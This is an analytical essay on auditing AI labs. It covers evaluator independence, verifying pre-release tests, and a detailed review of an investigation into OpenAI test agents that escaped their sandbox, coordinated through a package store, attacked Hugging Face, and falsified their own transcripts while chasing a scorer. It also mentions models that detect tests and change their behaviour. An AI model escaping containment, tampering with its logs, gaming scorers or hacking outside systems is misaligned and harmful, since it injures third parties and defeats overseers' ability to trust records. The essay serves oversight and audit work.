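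In September, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays for the work, and the two companies already had a joint business group to promote Anthropic's products. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. That seems right, because Accenture could lose much more than an evaluation contract by publishing an unwelcome report.

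METR does not accept payment from AI companies, apart from free use of their products. But it has disclosed that it has an incentive to stay on good terms with companies whose unreleased models it wants to study, and that some of its staff have close personal relationships with people who work at these companies. The field is small, so qualified evaluators with no such ties are hard to find.

METR's terms at Anthropic resemble an AAL-2 audit, with some of the access expected at AAL-3. But a team with ordinary employee access could still miss a training run that a few senior people had kept secret. The terms are also promises by Anthropic, and their value will be easier to judge after METR publishes a finding that Anthropic dislikes.

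### Was the required test run on the released model?

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends organising assessments around specific claims that an evaluator can verify or disprove. One claim that matters at almost any developer is that the company ran the required test before release, on the same model it released. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, calls a review of how a developer ran its own tests a "confirmatory" assessment.

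Suppose a developer released a model on 12 May 2026. The developer's safety policy required a test of the model's hacking ability and barred release if the model completed 40% or more of the tasks. The developer's files show a score of 31% on 5 May. A year later, an auditor divides the claim into parts, because each could be false while the others are true.

| Part of the claim | Developer's records | Outside check | What remains unverified |
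|---|---|---|---|
| The policy required this test | The policy and its edit history | An archived copy of the public policy from May 2026 | Exceptions that managers never published |
| The test took place | Test log and transcripts | The score in the safety report published on release day, and a repeat of the test | Failed attempts that the developer deleted |
| It used the released model | Hashes of the tested and released versions | Answers that outsiders saved soon after release | Small changes to the model or its safety filters |
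| It finished before release | Timestamps and the release approval | The release date and the date of the published score | Whether the managers who approved the release had read the result |

The auditor can run the test again on the saved version. If it scores 33%, the auditor knows that the saved version would have passed, but not that anyone tested it in May 2026. A developer that had forgotten to run the test could have invented the log in November, and the auditor would get the same result.

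The published safety report is much better evidence of timing, because people outside the company have had copies since release day. If it gave the score as 31%, close to the auditor's 33%, the developer had either run the test by then or guessed well. If someone invented a passing score by picking a whole number from 0 to 39 at random, the chance of landing within three points of 33% would be 7 in 40, or 17.5%. The chance of guessing five such scores that closely would be about 1 in 6,000, if the guesses were independent.

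A developer that had already tested a similar model could guess much more accurately. Close matches therefore show that the developer had probably tested something like the released model, but not that it had tested the exact version. Training might have continued for two days after the test and changed the model slightly. An auditor should be able to see this in the training log and the hashes, but the developer could have changed those records too unless it gave the hashes to an outsider at the time.

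Brundage and colleagues suggest using statistical signatures, which are patterns in a model's answers, to check whether an audited model is the one the public uses. By May 2027 the developer may have withdrawn the model, so the auditor would need answers that outside testers or customers had saved. Even then, the match would be imperfect, because customers use the model with the developer's hidden instructions and safety filters. If the developer had published the weights, the auditor could instead compare the hash of the public download with the hash of the saved version.

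Earlier failed tests are the hardest part to check. The developer may have kept only a passing result, as some drug laboratories did. Records of computer use might reveal the other runs if the tests were large, but small tests would barely show up. The people who ran the tests would know about the failures, so the auditor should interview several of them without their managers present. The terms that Apollo accepted at OpenAI would make such interviews difficult.

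Even a genuine test can give a misleading result, because some models change their behaviour when they detect a test. The auditor might find signs of this in the transcripts, but cannot rule it out just by confirming that the test took place.

Brundage and colleagues place this kind of check at AAL-2, where an auditor might report that it reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that the company followed its release rules. None of OpenAI's four initial assessments is designed to support that conclusion. A follow-up with Transluce, planned for early 2027, should come closer because it is meant to include information on how test results affect release decisions.

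In the example, the auditor could reasonably write that the saved version passes the test and that the developer published a similar score on release day. The auditor could add that they found no earlier failures in the logs, but should tell readers that the developer supplied those logs.

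## What outside investigators could establish from OpenAI's records in 2026

OpenAI supplied most of the evidence when outsiders investigated how its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can exploit software flaws, on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and unable to communicate with each other, but about 1,200 of them came to exchange messages through an internal store of software packages. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and were looking for ways to cheat. Some reached the internet, and about 700 joined an attack that got into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face shut them out and announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its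 agents were responsible, and said so publicly the next day.

### The terms of the investigation

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what OpenAI let the three investigators examine. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. On 29 July they and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did, what reasoning they wrote down, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself contributed.

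Everything else was out of scope, including how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, how well OpenAI investigated it, and whether it was part of a wider pattern. The investigation therefore mostly covered what the agents did rather than what OpenAI's managers knew or should have done.

OpenAI also set the period for the investigation, from 26 June to 13 July. It said it chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to the package store that day, a claim the investigators were not allowed to check. The period leaves out the first message boards, which agents set up in May, and the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems, which continued until 19 July.

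The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but made three visits totaling six days. OpenAI didn't pay them but gave them about $400,000 worth of free model use for the analysis. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could request data but not retrieve it from OpenAI's systems themselves, and they couldn't question the research model that did most of the hacking. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model, so its own researchers couldn't use it either.

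The investigators could publish the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other information that wasn't already public. It allowed them to quote only 30 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, out of more than 100 in their private report, so they paraphrased some of the others. They state that the text notes any other removal important to their conclusions.

### How the evidence grew

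| Visit | Agent transcripts | Message-board entries |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | About 150,000, then 1.2 million |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so | The same 1.2 million |
| 15–16 August | A further set of 1,196 that overlapped with the first, making about 1,300 in all | The same 1.2 million |

The full set of messages arrived late on the last day of the first visit, and the investigators wrote in their first draft that they couldn't draw confident conclusions. On 3 August they sent OpenAI a proposal for broader data, but offered to go ahead without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted the offer, saying that assembling the data would take substantial extra time.

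OpenAI had chosen the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the steps in the intrusion. During their second visit, the investigators checked this selection against 100 random messages from the message board. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could identify the agent that wrote the message for only three of them. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages about the attack and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

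OpenAI then provided the 1,196 transcripts, which came from a much simpler search for every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained both the message board's location and the prefix agents used for their messages. A simple rule is easier to audit than a selection of relevant cases because an outsider can work out what it would miss, but OpenAI still ran the search.

The larger set of transcripts changed the findings and added detail. Until the third visit, the investigators thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects. It was the name of the agent that started the board, and of a successor that handed out hundreds of assignments to other agents. The investigators also didn't learn until the third visit that agents had succeeded in tampering with transcripts. A report based on the first 285 transcripts could have described each one accurately and still missed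 both facts.

OpenAI deserves credit for inviting the investigators back, though they may have helped bring that about by telling readers in their second draft that most of the attack was probably missing from the data. Auditors have some power to get a scope limitation removed if they can publish it.

### Tracing a hundred messages

On the third visit, the investigators again tested whether the transcripts were complete. They took 100 random messages from the board, excluding file fragments, and had AI agents search the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. Working from the messages to the transcripts is the right way to test completeness, because a message with no matching action would suggest that part of the transcripts is missing.

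The search found the exact action for 93 messages. For six more, it found the agent that probably wrote the message but not the action, often because that part of the transcript was missing. It found no author for the remaining message. Wijk and colleagues concluded that agents in their data were responsible for "well over 95%" of relevant activity on the board. Because many transcripts had gaps, they estimated that the transcripts recorded a bit over 90% of that activity.

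One failure in 100 gives a best estimate of 99% coverage, but the usual sampling calculation can rule out only figures below about 95%. "Well over 95%" is therefore slightly overstated, though the conclusion that little was missing seems sound. That conclusion is more convincing because the same kind of test had already shown that the first set of transcripts was badly incomplete.

The test provides little evidence about activity away from the board. OpenAI found the transcripts by searching for agents that had dealt with the board, and the investigators then checked them against messages from the same board. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board would be missing from both the transcripts and the messages. Agents exchanged some files and messages elsewhere, but the investigators' scans of the transcripts suggested that this was a small minority of the communication.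 OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication through the package store. The investigators found this estimate plausible but did not check it carefully.

OpenAI also supplied both the messages and the transcripts they were checked against. If it had withheld the transcripts behind a tenth of the messages but left the messages in place, a sample of 100 messages would almost certainly have revealed the gap. But the test gives little protection against the removal of both, because investigators can't trace a message they don't have. Such a removal would be hard to hide completely, since other agents might have quoted or answered the missing messages in their own transcripts. There is no evidence that OpenAI tried this.

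There is much less evidence for the days before 7 July. OpenAI told the investigators that it switched to a new copy of the package store on 6 July, which erased the messages on the earlier board. They saw one transcript from before the switch and otherwise relied on OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps. But OpenAI's technical report, published the same day as theirs, says that the company preserved the old copy's storage when taking it offline on 5 July. Both statements may be true if the new copy started empty and OpenAI still has the old one. Some of the earlier messages may then survive, and an auditor should ask for them.

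### Could the records themselves be wrong?

OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no sign of redaction. Like any written representation, the attestation is weak evidence. The content of the transcripts is better evidence that they are genuine, because a company inventing records to protect itself would be very unlikely to invent hundreds of its own agents attacking another firm. But this doesn't show that the transcripts are complete, since a company could hand over a great deal of embarrassing material and withhold something worse.

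Most of the transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity, partly because the agents' computing environments sometimes reset to an earlier state, which erased the recent part of the record. Some transcripts also seem to have stopped early.

About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the agents themselves had falsified. The investigators found only small, obvious cases, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. The cold-storage company's freezer had no way to edit its own temperature log, but an AI agent may be able to interfere with the log that describes it. If it can, an automatic log is much less of an improvement on a form filled in by a technician.

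The board's records have a similar weakness. OpenAI copied them on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held them. The investigators saw agents try to delete or change messages, but saw no attempt succeed. They had no transcripts from 19 July, so they could not rule out that agents had altered the board, though they thought it unlikely.

The transcripts also had no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it couldn't supply them within the time and computing available. The investigators estimated the times from moments when an agent had happened to see the time, for example in a reply from a website. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating them from the others. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. This test somewhat overstates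 the method's accuracy, because the known times tended to occur close together. OpenAI also looked up the correct times of 20 actions, and the estimates were accurate to within a few minutes. The investigators could therefore be fairly confident about the order of the main events, but not always about the order of two actions a few minutes apart.

A more serious problem is that the investigators left most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text), so nobody could read them all in six days. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that the investigators sometimes didn't notice for a while, including leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart. The GPT-5.6 Sol agents also tended to describe the attacking agents too charitably.

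GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models behind the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved. Wijk and colleagues say they can't rule out that it misled them, although they noticed no specific lie. They could have reduced this risk by having another company's model repeat some of the analysis, if OpenAI had let it read the transcripts. They argue that they couldn't have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI help, which is hard to dispute. But some of their findings therefore depend on how OpenAI's model interpreted OpenAI's records.

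### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face detected and responded to the break-in itself, and had its own records of it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent system. The disclosure appeared four days before OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, so OpenAI's records can't have influenced it.

A longer reconstruction followed in late July. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions between 9 and 13 July from logs that the agents had left on another company's computers, and compared them with its own systems' logs (method quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contributed to the reconstruction, which makes the document less independent than the first announcement.

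The best evidence that the two companies were describing the same attack comes from 20 July. According to OpenAI, its staff found Hugging Face passwords or keys among files that its agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. In its own investigation, it had also found the name of OpenAI's package store and the same outside storage account. Each company had collected its evidence before it knew the other was investigating the same event, so neither could have arranged the match.

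Hugging Face could see much less of what had happened inside OpenAI. When the reconstruction came out, the programmer Simon Willison noted in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) that people were still waiting for OpenAI to explain how the agents had escaped.

The agents' motives were also hard to judge from outside. Hugging Face's investigators believed that the agents were after test materials and reference solutions, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The transcripts suggest that the agents mainly wanted to learn about an automated scorer. They had already worked out how to produce the answers but wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. In a sample of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, about 60% mainly wanted to learn about the scorer and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or other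 agents' transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol classified the agents, and the investigators had no time to check the classifications in detail. They also found the two motives hard to tell apart in many cases.

### California's count of incidents

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and created a public nuisance by testing dangerous models without proper safeguards. It is asking the court to order changes and impose penalties. No court has ruled on the claims.

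According to IBTimes UK, California's complaint alleges that OpenAI publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, but told the state's investigators about more than 80. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) adds that the higher number exceeds what outside researchers have found. If the state is right, someone relying on OpenAI's public reports would have known about only about a third of the incidents.

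Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the 80 are cases OpenAI itself reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The counts may differ partly because they define an incident differently. OpenAI has also been reviewing its models' past activity, so it may have found some cases too recently to publish them.

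Both counts come from OpenAI, so comparing them can't reveal how many incidents are on neither list. California alleges that the extent of OpenAI's violations is unknown because the company lacks transparency, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand what its models did, and would keep sharing information with the attorney general.

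The state had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October, which METR and Redwood had no power to do. By early August, 15 other attorneys general had also directed OpenAI in writing to preserve everything related to the Hugging Face intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). OpenAI will find it harder to excuse any loss of relevant records since then.

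### Was the investigation independent?

OpenAI treats the METR and Redwood report as independent, and Pusateri cited independent reports in the company's defence against California. The investigators also call the report independent in its title. They have some good reasons, since they took no fee, wrote their own report and published its weaknesses at length. They also asked for data OpenAI had not originally offered, and eventually got most of it.

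*Mother Jones* objected that OpenAI kept too much of the final say in its later agreements with assessors, and the same objection applies here. OpenAI chose the period, excluded its own decisions from the questions, supplied the data and could redact the result. It also commented on drafts, and in response the investigators corrected errors and changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone.

The strongest evidence of pressure is in the investigators' own footnote. They write that METR's work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future. They say this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their substantive conclusions. METR's edition of the report, also by Wijk and colleagues, describes Greenblatt as contracting with METR, so readers shouldn't count METR and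 Redwood as two separate checks.

OpenAI's technical report isn't a separate check, because it drew partly on the investigators' work. The investigators didn't see the report before publication or confirm its claims. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that the report omits the exact prompt OpenAI gave the agents. The investigators summarise the instructions, which told agents to use only the intended flaw in each program.

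The investigators seem to have reasoned independently, but they relied on OpenAI for access. This matters more for reassuring statements about what the records don't contain than for findings that embarrass OpenAI, which it had no reason to invent.

### Which findings can readers rely on?

| Finding | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Matching evidence that the two companies collected separately | Established |
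| Agents used a shared board to coordinate the attack | 1.2 million entries, and transcripts of agents writing them | Established, unless OpenAI forged both |
| Agents falsified parts of some transcripts | At least 96 transcripts with clear signs of it | Established, but the number may be too low |
| About 700 agents took part | An AI model's classification of the transcripts | Probable |
| Most agents that joined wanted to learn about the scorer | An AI model's reading of 100 transcripts | Probable |
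| No agent tried to warn a human | An AI search of about 1,300 transcripts | Probable for agents that used the board |
| OpenAI withheld no relevant transcripts or messages | OpenAI's statements, and tests on data it supplied | Not testable |
| Nothing critical is missing from 26 June to 6 July | One transcript and OpenAI's attestation | Not testable with the data supplied |

The search for warnings found three to six agents that had considered alerting a human, but none of them did. Finding no warnings is more informative here than it would ordinarily be, because the transcripts covered nearly all the activity on the board and would usually include an agent's attempt to contact somebody. The data would not include an agent that stayed off the board and raised the alarm.

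The investigators had agreed not to examine whether OpenAI could have stopped the attack earlier. OpenAI reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package store to leave each other messages. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI found more signs of a break-in on 5 July, tightened some controls, and restarted its cyber tests two days later. It says its incident response leaders didn't realise at the time how significant the agents' messages were.

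This account is damaging enough to be credible about what it covers, but only OpenAI's internal messages and the people involved could show who read the June alert and what they understood. California may be able to obtain that evidence through the court.
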